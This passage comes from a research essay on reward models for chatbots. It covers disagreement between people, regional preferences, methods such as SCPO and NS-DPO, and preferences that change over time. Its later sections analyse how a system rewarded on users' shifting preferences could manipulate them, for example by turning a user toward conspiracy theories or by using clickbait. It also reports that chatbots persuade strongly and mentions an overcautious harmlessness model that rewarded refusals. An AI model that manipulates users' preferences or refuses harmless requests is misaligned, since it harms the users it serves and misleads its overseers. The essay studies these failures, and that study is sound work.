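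The last objection is that personal models could isolate people by confirming what they already believe. Gârbacea acknowledges this risk and proposes that models satisfy preferences while still exposing users to a range of views. She also points to the opposite danger, citing a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This evidence doesn't settle which danger is greater, and a user who asked for a concise summary of both sides would avoid both.

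These objections don't show that a reward model must fail when people disagree. In the opening example, the fitted score favours A because it doesn't distinguish between the two groups, and the theorems about hidden context, cycles and lost benefit set limits on a score, or a policy, that everyone shares. A reward model that takes the person as an input can avoid these limits to the extent that it learns what that person wants, except when one response, such as a public notice or a reply in a group chat, has to serve many people at once.

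## Preferences that differ by region

Developers usually know a new user's country but little else about them. If people's preferences for chatbot responses were similar within countries but differed between them, one reward model per country would bring most of the benefits of personal reward models with far less data. A single worldwide reward model would also serve many countries badly, as the argument against a complete reward model assumes. Both conclusions depend on how much preferences vary between countries compared with within them.

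### Do people in different countries prefer different responses?

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots and rate the answers. They recruited everyone through a website for paid research participants. The US and UK samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and the researchers spread the remaining participants across other regions. All the participants spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

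Model rankings differed by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. But the order of the top ten models also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. People in different regions also chose different topics to discuss, which affects the rankings. Zephyr-7b, for example, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones.

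Americans disagreed considerably among themselves. If they saw the most popular model's answer alongside answers from three other models picked at random, they would choose it about 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most would still prefer another model's answer.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) removed the effect of topic by showing people the same prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were everyday requests, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom." For each prompt, participants chose between four short responses in a local language (or English, for half of the Indian sample). One response was a language model's default answer, and the other three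 expressed values at the two ends and the middle of a scale.

Most of the prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular ones, and the second from economic and physical security to self-expression. For instance, someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want comfort that draws on their faith or comfort that doesn't mention it.

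Preferences varied widely within every country, but the spread was much the same in all five. This is surprising because these two scales are known for separating countries. The researchers suggest that the World Values Survey separates them because it asks about God, abortion and national pride, which seldom come up when someone wants help with a headline or a wedding toast. Their own survey had only 60 prompts, and participants judged responses to other people's requests. It also mostly tested these two scales, so people in different countries could still differ in how formal, blunt or detailed they like answers to be.

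### How much of the variation lies between countries

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes a long-running disagreement among researchers about how much nationality matters to people's values. Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nationality has a stronger effect than demographic differences within a nation. Both could be right, because nationality may predict a person's values better than any other single factor and still predict them poorly.

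*From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) found that, after adjusting for demographic differences, country accounted for between 4% and 6% of the variance in people's views on using language models for emotional support. People in the UK and the US were notably positive, and people in the Netherlands were the most sceptical.

To see what 5% means, suppose that opinions follow bell curves and that one country's average is one standard deviation above the average for all countries. A random person from that country would be more favourable than a random person from a typical country about 56% of the time, so a developer who knew only their countries could guess which of the two was more favourable slightly better than chance.

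Wightman, Bied and De Bie studied how closely people's values match those of language models. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Country alone explained about as much of the variation in how well people matched the models as 15 other characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Country and those characteristics together explained considerably more than either did alone. A person's country is therefore useful to know and easy to collect, but someone who agrees with a model's survey answers won't necessarily like its responses.

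Preferences do differ by region, then, but for everyday requests these differences seem smaller than those between people in the same region. Region should matter much more where people in one country largely agree with each other and differ from people elsewhere, as they often do about customs, manners and idioms.

### Do reward models recognise what suits a culture?

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 items covering ten cultures, each represented by a language, and four subjects: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use. A reward model must pick the one suitable response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

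Qwen3-235B, a language model used as a judge, had the highest average score, 76.5%. The best scalar reward model scored 73.0%. The leading models did consistently well on safety and worst on values, where their scores also varied most between cultures.

Across all the reward models, scores tended to be higher in languages with more text available for training. The results do not show a simple Western advantage, however. Qwen3-235B scored 83.4% in German and 69.9% in Arabic, but it scored higher in Thai (79.8%) than in English (71.5%).

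CARB mostly tests knowledge of cultures. Leading language models wrote the suitable responses from reference notes about the culture, and various models wrote the unsuitable ones from notes that deliberately didn't match. Human annotators checked samples and agreed more than 80% of the time, so doubtful labels may explain some of the errors. Knowing that a custom exists is easier than knowing which of two accurate descriptions of it local people would prefer. The questions about values come from the World Values Survey, and a single "suitable" answer has to represent a population whose members disagree.

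The researchers also tested whether the scores depend on cultural content or on surface cues. They took 100 items each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed the responses in several ways. One change altered the cultural content but kept the label, so a response might still say "in China" but describe the wrong custom. The others kept the content but removed the label, translated the response or reworded it. A good reward model's scores should shift a lot after the first change and hardly at all after the others. This was true of the three best of the ten reward models tested, while the other seven models' scores shifted more after the superficial changes. Reward models can therefore avoid relying on surface cues, though the weaker ones do not.

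A policy trained against one of the weaker models could learn to mention a country's name without learning anything about the country. This matters because CARB scores predicted the results of training. When the researchers trained the same policy against 17 different reward models, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the policy did on cultural tests. Scores on a translated version of RewardBench, a general benchmark, explained less than 10%.

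### A reward model tested in seven countries

Unlike the tasks in CARB, most of what people want from a chatbot has no reference answer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used the PRISM ratings to test how well a small general reward model from the OpenAssistant project predicts people's own choices in seven countries. The model predicted 58.6% of choices on average, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy ranged from 51.6% in Mexico to 64.1% in South Africa.

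These figures don't establish a regional bias. Oh and colleagues left out the US and the UK because they took those countries to represent majority opinion, so the figures can't be compared with results for either country. The reward model might predict American choices just as poorly. Many of the choices were also between answers with similar ratings. The researchers turned slider ratings into preferences, and in one Chilean example the "preferred" answer had a rating of 94 and the "rejected" one 93, although participants never saw the numbers.

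The Mexican result is especially uncertain. The reported percentages imply that the model predicted 63 of 122 test comparisons correctly. The margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person contributed several comparisons. Mexican preferences might therefore be no harder to predict than those in the other countries.

A larger reward model, Tülu 3, averaged 62.6%, but it also scored 51.6% in Mexico. So a better general model helps in some countries, which suggests that part of the shortfall was unrelated to culture.

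### Raters, responses and the base model

When a reward model favours some people's preferences, the bias can come from the raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data came from 115 people, 28 of whom supplied most of it. Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by letting different groups pick a language model and checking how everyone else had rated it. Models picked by groups of 100 American men tended to suit Americans as a whole less well than models picked by representative groups of 100. Smaller groups were also more likely to pick a poor model, so a developer needs enough raters as well as varied ones.

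Recruiting varied raters helps little if the responses they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 language models answer the prompts from their survey, and in English nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. A set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When a set has no traditional answer, raters who would prefer one cannot choose it, so their comparisons do not record that preference.

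To remedy this, the researchers asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then had GPT-4o choose between responses according to a particular value and trained other models on its choices. Training barely moved these models towards that value when the responses were ordinary ones, even if they came from 21 different models. When the responses were deliberately varied, the trained models' answers expressed the value better than before training in roughly 70–90% of cases. The researchers used the same method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, two thirds of them in languages other than English.

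This result also limits what the PRISM figures can show. PRISM's responses came from 21 models with similar leanings, so a reward model could predict people's choices between these responses but still be poor at predicting what those people would want if they had a wider choice.

Bias can also come from the base model, the language model that developers turn into a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama scored words about individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based models did. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based model's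 top answer was "Love" and a Llama-based model's was "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to these words before any post-training.

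More comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, which was small after roughly 100,000. But a similar gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen remained after the same number. A pair of public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and the experiment compares base models instead of countries. It does show that a few thousand comparisons may not be enough, even if they come from the right people, and a small country usually has only that many.

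A base model's values may not match those of the country where its developer works. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared language models' answers on values with those of Chinese and American participants, and found that even Chinese-made models were closer to the Americans. Writing the prompt in Chinese or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person moved its answers toward those of the Chinese participants, but did not remove the American lean. A likely reason is that developers everywhere train on much of the same web text.

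### Retraining for one country

The simplest fix would be to tell the reward model whose preferences to apply. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested this on controversial topics and found that it was not enough. The reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

Oh and colleagues instead retrained the general reward model on each country's comparisons. Their two-step method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), uses the original model as a reference point.

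The general model estimates the probability that the response the local rater preferred is the better one. SCPO first drops the comparisons where this probability is high, because they add little to what the model already predicts. In the best version, the cut-off was 70%, which kept 58% of the comparisons.

The second step weights the comparisons. If the general model scores the rejected response higher than the one the rater preferred by a gap g, SCPO multiplies that comparison's loss by e^(−g/T), where T is a setting close to 1. With T = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.61, a gap of 1 gives 0.37 and a gap of 3 gives 0.05. Comparisons where the general model scores the rater's preferred response higher keep their full weight.

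The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries, first on all test comparisons and then only on those where the general model disagreed with the local rater.

| Reward model | All comparisons | Where the general model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on all local comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only (50% cut-off) | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
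| SCPO, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone made the model worse than guessing, because it learned only from the general model's mistakes and started reversing the general model's correct judgements too. Adding the weights fixed this.

SCPO's gain over plain fine-tuning is small, at 1.3 points. Of every 100 comparisons, the general model gets about 59 right and 41 wrong. SCPO corrects roughly 12 of the 41 but gets 7 of the 59 wrong, while plain fine-tuning corrects 11 and gets 8 wrong. Oh and colleagues tried different settings on the same country comparisons they report, so some of SCPO's advantage may come from tuning. Before tuning, it scored 62.7%. On Tülu 3, filtering and weighting together did slightly worse than leaving the model alone, and weighting by itself gained only half a point.

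Even the improvement from plain fine-tuning may not come from learning cultural preferences. PRISM's answers were short and often about contentious topics, and a reward model could improve just by adapting to answers like these. Training a reward model on Chilean participants' choices and testing it on Mexican participants' choices would show how much of the gain is specific to a country.

### What the weighting assumes

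Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement with the general model probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to reflect an error or an extreme opinion. Some of their examples support this. One of the responses with the most extreme scores was about slicing a cheesecake and ended in stray computer code.

Another of the paper's examples points the other way. A Canadian who asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese preferred an answer that thanked them for asking and encouraged them over one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The rejected response reads like a continuation of the question, but the general model scored it 6.25 points higher. With T = 1, this comparison gets a weight of about 0.002, so SCPO almost entirely ignores it, even though the rater was plainly right.

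The weighting therefore assumes that the general model is roughly right about every country and that real differences are small. If the model were badly wrong about what people in some country want, the comparisons that could correct it would get the least weight. A developer could reduce this risk by checking how many local raters agree, because 50 people who share a strong disagreement with the general model are unlikely to have all misplaced the slider.

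### Teaching a judge to reason about a culture

Think-as-Locals, a method from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, trains a generative reward model to write criteria suited to the culture before it chooses between two responses. For a question about a funeral in Japan, the model might first write that the answer should use formal language and describe local customs correctly. As in *C2*, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct verdicts. The model also gets a reward based on how much its criteria raise the probability it assigns to the correct verdict.

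Training raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%, compared with 76.0% for the far larger Qwen3-235B. The trained judge also responded more to changes in cultural content and less to changes in wording. Much of the improvement probably comes from the training data, since a rival method reached 75.5% when retrained on the same data.

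*CRISP* (2026) also suggests that suitable data matter more than model size. It trained reward models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on preferences about socially appropriate behaviour in particular cultures. In best-of-n selection on two cultural benchmarks, both did better than much larger general reward models.

These gains are far larger than SCPO's, probably because the tasks differ. A model can learn a custom from examples and apply it to new questions. Predicting which of two acceptable answers a particular Chilean will like is harder, because Chileans disagree with each other and knowing their culture doesn't change that.

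### Why language is not region

One finding seems to contradict the need for local data. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) machine-translated about 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version and tested it on a translated benchmark. In all four languages, the reward models trained in English scored on average 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points higher than those trained in the language of the test. The researchers' explanation is that training in English disturbs the base model's existing knowledge of languages the least.

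The result is useful for a developer who wants to judge mathematics or safety in Korean, but it involves no Korean preferences. The Korean reward model learned from translations of the judgements used to train the English one, and the test's correct answers were also translations. The experiment shows that a reward model can apply one set of preferences in several languages, but it can't show whether Koreans share those preferences.

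The transfer was also uneven. Training in English raised scores on Chinese reasoning by 17 to 27 points but lowered them on ordinary Chinese chat by 11 to 14. Chat depends more on tone and phrasing, which may explain the drop, but poor translation could also be responsible.

People in different regions can share a language. Spanish is the main language of both Chile and Mexico, so a reward model that uses language to guess a user's region can't distinguish Chileans from Mexicans. South Africans, Indians and Americans may all write to a chatbot in English. CARB uses languages to represent cultures, so its Arabic score covers people from Morocco to Iraq. The seven-country study distinguishes Chile from Mexico but uses only conversations in English, and the people in those countries who are comfortable in English may not be typical.

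### When a regional majority prefers something harmful

If most raters in a country prefer a chatbot to tell a woman with a violent husband to keep the matter within the family, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give that advice a high score, even though it may put her in danger. Kirk and colleagues ask more generally whether there are limits to "legitimate" human feedback, since people can prefer things that harm themselves or conflict with other people's interests.

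The case for following the regional majority is that the people who define harm for AI companies come from a small number of countries. They may treat their own customs as neutral and other people's as dangerous. This is a good reason to let regions decide about formality, humour or whether condolences should mention God, where a wrong choice mainly annoys the person who asked.

That reason is much weaker in the case of the violent husband. Whether the advice makes injury more likely doesn't depend on what the raters approve of, and the raters aren't the ones at risk. If the true reward is the user's later benefit, the raters' approval is only evidence of it, and in this case poor evidence.

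Preferences also differ within a region, since much of their variation lies within countries. Training can amplify the preferences of a country's majority. With β = 0.5 and a starting policy that gives two answers equally often, the trained policy would give one of them 84% of the time if 70% of the country's raters preferred it. A regional reward model can therefore protect a country from foreigners' preferences while making things worse for its own minorities, whom the majority's preference may harm.

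SCPO's weighting is meant partly to keep cultural alignment from entrenching harmful content "under the guise of representativeness", as Oh and colleagues put it. But distance from a general model is a poor measure of harm. The weighting discounts most of a harmless preference if it is unusual, while a harmful preference keeps its full weight if the general model shares it, as it might share some stereotypes, given what Elle found.

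A developer can instead check for harm separately, but subtracting a fixed penalty from responses that fail the check may not be enough. If 90% of local raters prefer a harmful answer, the fitted reward model scores it 2.2 points above the alternative, so it would still be ahead after a penalty of 2. Removing every response that fails the check, and letting the regional reward model rank the rest, prevents this however large the majority is. However, the check's mistakes then affect every country. An overcautious check, like the harmlessness model that rewarded refusals to discuss yogurt, would make the chatbot less useful in all of them.

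Some conflicts between regional preferences have no factual answer. A majority in one country may regard a joke about a prophet as seriously harmful, while people elsewhere regard a chatbot's refusal to tell it as censorship. A regional default that individual users can change seems better than a worldwide rule or a strict regional one, at least for private conversations. It follows the majority's preference without imposing it on those who disagree. It won't satisfy people who object to anyone being able to request the joke, and a better reward model can't settle their objection, which is about what other people should be allowed to read.

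## Preferences that change over time

A reward model trained on the right people's preferences can still go out of date. Its raters may have preferred an answer that a new law has since made wrong, or a chirpy tone that they now find tiresome. The standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for when each judgement was made, so it averages old judgements with new ones. The harm from this averaging depends on how fast preferences change. A developer also needs to know why they changed to decide whether to follow them.

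### Four reasons preferences change

Facts and norms change. Son and colleagues cite research on how Americans' perception of the risk from Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, shifted over time. People who think the risk has risen will want a different answer than they did before to the same question about a holiday in Brazil.

The population of users changes. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's early users prefer answer A, but only 30% of later users do. Once the two groups are the same size, overall support for A will have fallen to 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

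People's preferences change as they learn something or tire of it. A beginner at programming may want every line of code explained, and six months later want only the code.

The AI system changes what people want. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may come to prefer that to talking to a friend.

Preference drift is change in preferences that would happen without the AI system, such as change due to new facts, new norms or a different mix of users. If the system causes the change, it is influence. Learning and boredom can be either. For example, a programmer who no longer needs explanations after practice at work has drifted, while a user who is tired of one chatbot's jokes has been influenced by that chatbot.

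A developer would usually want the reward model to follow preferences that drift on their own. Following changes that the AI system caused is riskier, because training may then reward the system for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy.

### How much do preferences between AI responses move?

There is little evidence from real people, and most of it covers a few weeks. The best study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), who adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions of a chatbot, ranging from warm and sociable to cold and formal. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and rated it after each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

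In the first session, people rated the sociable versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the sociable versions and rose by 0.19 for the formal ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two throughout the month.

A reward model trained on first conversations would therefore overestimate the appeal of sociability, but it would still rank the versions correctly. If the trend had continued, the lead would have vanished after about 11 more sessions, but nobody measured those sessions. Each person also used only one version, so the ratings don't show which of two versions anyone would choose.

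In *Tailored to you*, participants in every condition saw their chatbot as more competent and useful as the sessions went on. A rise that applies equally to all responses cancels out when raters compare two of them, but it would mislead a developer who compared this month's average rating with last month's. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion. In their first week with a new chatbot, they tended to rate it much as they had rated their existing companion, and their ratings then changed from week to week. First impressions of a chatbot may therefore partly reflect experience with an earlier one.

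*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their answers when asked again which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

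Some of this must be noise, because the figure pools repeats within one session with repeats on different days. But there were also signs of real change. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the least consistent people, a model's errors usually grew as the person made more choices after it was trained.

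Many participants came to rely more on whichever feature of the patients mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case the later answers are better. As Keswani and colleagues point out, researchers can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, so they would have to ask people for their reasons.

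None of these studies asked people to compare the same pairs of AI responses months apart, which would be the direct test. Preferences between responses almost certainly change, but nobody has a good estimate of how much they change in a year.

### Discounting old comparisons

With so few long records of real change, researchers mostly test remedies on changes they have simulated. Son and colleagues start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on the time t:

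P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(x,A,t) − r(x,B,t)).

They want the reward at the present time T. Instead of modelling how preferences moved, they treat every comparison as evidence about today's reward, and give it less weight the older it is. The loss for a comparison from time t is

loss = −γ^(T−t−1) × ln σ(r(x,y_w,T) − r(x,y_l,T)),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The latest comparisons, from time T − 1, keep their full weight. Their method, NS-DPO (non-stationary direct preference optimisation), puts DPO's implicit reward into this formula, so it needs no separate reward model and takes no more computation than DPO.

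Suppose raters compare A and B equally often in each of 24 months. Support for A is 70% for the first 12 months and 30% for the last 12. A's score should now be 0.85 below B's, since ln(30/70) = −0.85. A fit that weights all months equally uses the overall support of 50% and gives a gap of 0.

With a monthly discount of γ = 0.8, the latest month has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, and the first month 0.006. The weights total 4.66 for the last 12 months and 0.32 for the first 12. Weighted support for A is (4.66 × 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.7) / 4.98 = 32.6%, which gives a gap of ln(0.326/0.674) = −0.73.

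The weighting reduces the effective sample size. The standard measure is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 4.98² / 2.78 = 8.9 months of data instead of 24. This makes the margin of error √(24/8.9) = 1.64 times as wide, with no benefit to the developer if preferences never changed.

| Monthly discount γ | Fitted gap (truth: −0.85) | Effective months of data |
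|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0 | 24 |
| 0.95 | −0.24 | 21.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.46 | 16.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.73 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 3.0 |

Collecting data for longer doesn't help much. At γ = 0.8, the effective sample can never exceed (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 months' worth, even after decades of collection.

A developer could instead discard all data older than a cut-off. Using only the last 12 months would give the exact gap and 12 effective months, which is better than every row in the table, but only because the cut-off falls where preferences changed. An 18-month window would give a gap of −0.27. In Son and colleagues' simulations, too, a window could match discounting, but its results depended more on choosing the right length.

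Both methods discount older comparisons at the same rate for every subject. Comparisons of advice on treating a burn lose weight as quickly as comparisons of slang, although good advice for burns hasn't changed. Setting a separate discount rate for each subject would waste less data, if the developer could tell in which subjects preferences were changing.

### What the theory and experiments support

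Son and colleagues prove a bound on their method's regret, which is the average reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one for current preferences. The bound grows with the square root of the total drift and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The usual bound for fixed preferences shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

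The proof assumes a policy built from a weighted sum of fixed features, comparisons from every period, and a known limit on total drift. The limit matters because if preferences keep changing at a constant rate, total drift grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the bound rises as more are collected.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on three datasets to which they had added preference drift. The first used survey answers on global issues that shifted over 100 time steps from the opinions of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. In the second, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the switch came late and the two models labelled nearly all comparisons differently, NS-DPO led by up to 20 percentage points. In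 the third, the labels changed from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and NS-DPO led by more than 10 points when the change was gradual.

Preferences had to change drastically for discounting to help much. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed about equally when the old and new labels differed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, though on the helpfulness and safety data discounting also helped at 70%. Real raters are unlikely to reverse most of their judgements within the life of one dataset. For the third dataset, the researchers also set the discount using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. A slightly wrong discount may not matter much, since in their small synthetic test any γ from 0.5 to 0.97 kept accuracy above 80%. Discounting also did no harm when they trained on data without drift.

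They also tried writing the time step into each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, which made no meaningful difference. The time step gave the model enough information to distinguish old preferences from new ones, but the model evidently didn't learn to use it.

### Retraining and fresh comparisons

Discounting helps a developer make better use of existing data, but the finished model still starts to go out of date on the day of its release. Suppose support for A falls steadily from 70% to 30% over two years, or 1.67 points a month, and the developer retrains every six months on the latest three months of comparisons. Those comparisons are on average 1.5 months old at retraining and 7.5 months old just before the next one, so the estimate of support is between 2.5 and 12.5 points too high. A delay like this would be tolerable for most matters of style, but much worse for a question whose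 correct answer changed overnight.

The KL penalty doesn't help when preferences change, because it keeps the policy close to its starting point whether or not the reward is out of date. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes updating a model's weights as the slowest form of feedback available and argues for corrections that act while the model is running.

A developer can shorten the delay by continuously collecting comparisons from users or paid raters and updating the reward model as they arrive. This also weakens the concern raised by the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which is about objectives that nobody corrects later. But training makes the policy favor the responses raters already prefer, which leaves few comparisons that could reveal a change. If 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, a policy that started out even will write A 98% of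 the time. Two responses sampled from that policy will include one of each kind only about 4% of the time, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 comparisons will contain any evidence on whether people have shifted toward B.

The remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing some responses that currently look second best. *PEARL* (2026) tests a method of this kind on simulated users. Over the first three rounds of training, 75% of the users gradually reversed their preferences, coming to like least what they had liked most, and every method's average reward fell sharply. Exploring reduced PEARL's reward while preferences were changing but helped once they settled, and by the tenth round PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a "greedy" method that always chose whatever looked best.

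The result in *PEARL* depends on preferences eventually settling. The paper excludes preferences that drift forever as unrealistic. That may be fair for one person getting used to a product, but norms and facts keep changing, and a developer facing those changes would have to keep exploring.

### Inferring new preferences from a few examples

A reward model could also adapt without retraining. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) put a handful of a person's choices into the model's input and have it predict that person's next choice. The model learns during training how to infer tastes from examples, as a language model can pick up a task from a few demonstrations in its prompt. When the person's preferences change, the developer only has to replace the old examples with recent ones. This personalises the model without keeping a fixed profile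 of the user.

The researchers found that choices alone weren't enough for people unlike those in the training data. Their explanation is that a choice shows which response someone prefers but not how strongly, and they recover the strength from the time the person took. In the standard psychological model of quick decisions, evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. Score each choice +1 for A and −1 for B. In their version of that model,

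reward gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time).

If the gap is 1, people choose A 73% of the time, so the average choice is 0.46. The average time is 0.23 units. If the gap is 3, the average choice is 0.91 and the average time is 0.15 units. The formula gives the right gap in both cases.

Response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88% on simulated people of an unfamiliar type. The researchers also used records of 42 real people choosing between pairs of snacks. Given 16 examples from each person it had not trained on, the model predicted 63% of choices without response times and 71% with them. Given four examples, it predicted 58% without them and 61% with them.

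Choices alone can show how strong a preference is if there are enough of them, since a 60/40 split implies a reward gap of 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model. Response times make it easier to estimate that strength from a few examples. Sun and colleagues go too far in calling adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", because their theorem concerns a simplified one-layer model that has to decode everyone's choices with the same linear formula.

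Response times may also be less useful for text, because how long someone takes to choose between two answers depends on the answers' length and on interruptions. The experiments also tested new people, not the same people after a change of mind, so they show that the method can adapt to different people's preferences but not that it can keep up as one person's preferences change.

### When the system changes the preference

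All these remedies treat the newest preferences as the ones to satisfy, which is a mistake if the AI system produced them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, extends the mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover preferences that the system can change. In their model, each of a person's possible states of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The developer has to decide which state's reward function to use when evaluating those actions.

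In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. He would rate this at −100 beforehand and +100 as a believer. If the developer adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him scores −100 once and +100 at every later step. From the third step onwards, the total is higher than if the system had left him alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

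| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Rules out helping them improve on that |
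| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their preferences on their natural course | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Misses harm that comes later, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every possible state, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | May allow nothing at all |

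Optimizing the initial reward gives the system no incentive to create new preferences, but it can entrench existing ones. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer learns his reward function, the best policy keeps him believing, even if he later starts to have doubts. Optimizing the initial reward can also push someone away from their starting preferences. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is miserable.

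Regular retraining may not help here, because once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will tell the developer at each retraining that he wants more of them. Discounting old comparisons would only make the reward model fit his new taste sooner. Son and colleagues place their method closest to the privileged and initial rewards, since it treats today's preferences as the right ones and applies them to future users.

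These examples use numbers chosen to make the point, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it often will. Ordinary chatbot training is also less exposed to these failures than Bob's system. It resembles the final reward because raters judge a response after reading it, and the myopic reward because the reward covers only that response. A response can still flatter or mislead the rater, but it gets no reward for changing what the rater wants next week. Training on months of feedback from the same users would remove that protection. Shortening the period over which reward is counted prevents slow manipulation but encourages clickbait, which damages trust only later.

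Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count, and the researchers think AI systems might reach similarly acceptable compromises.

### How strongly do chatbots influence people?

Chatbots are very persuasive when instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts had chosen their issues, done their research, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports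 that seven leading models, tested on 19,145 people, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

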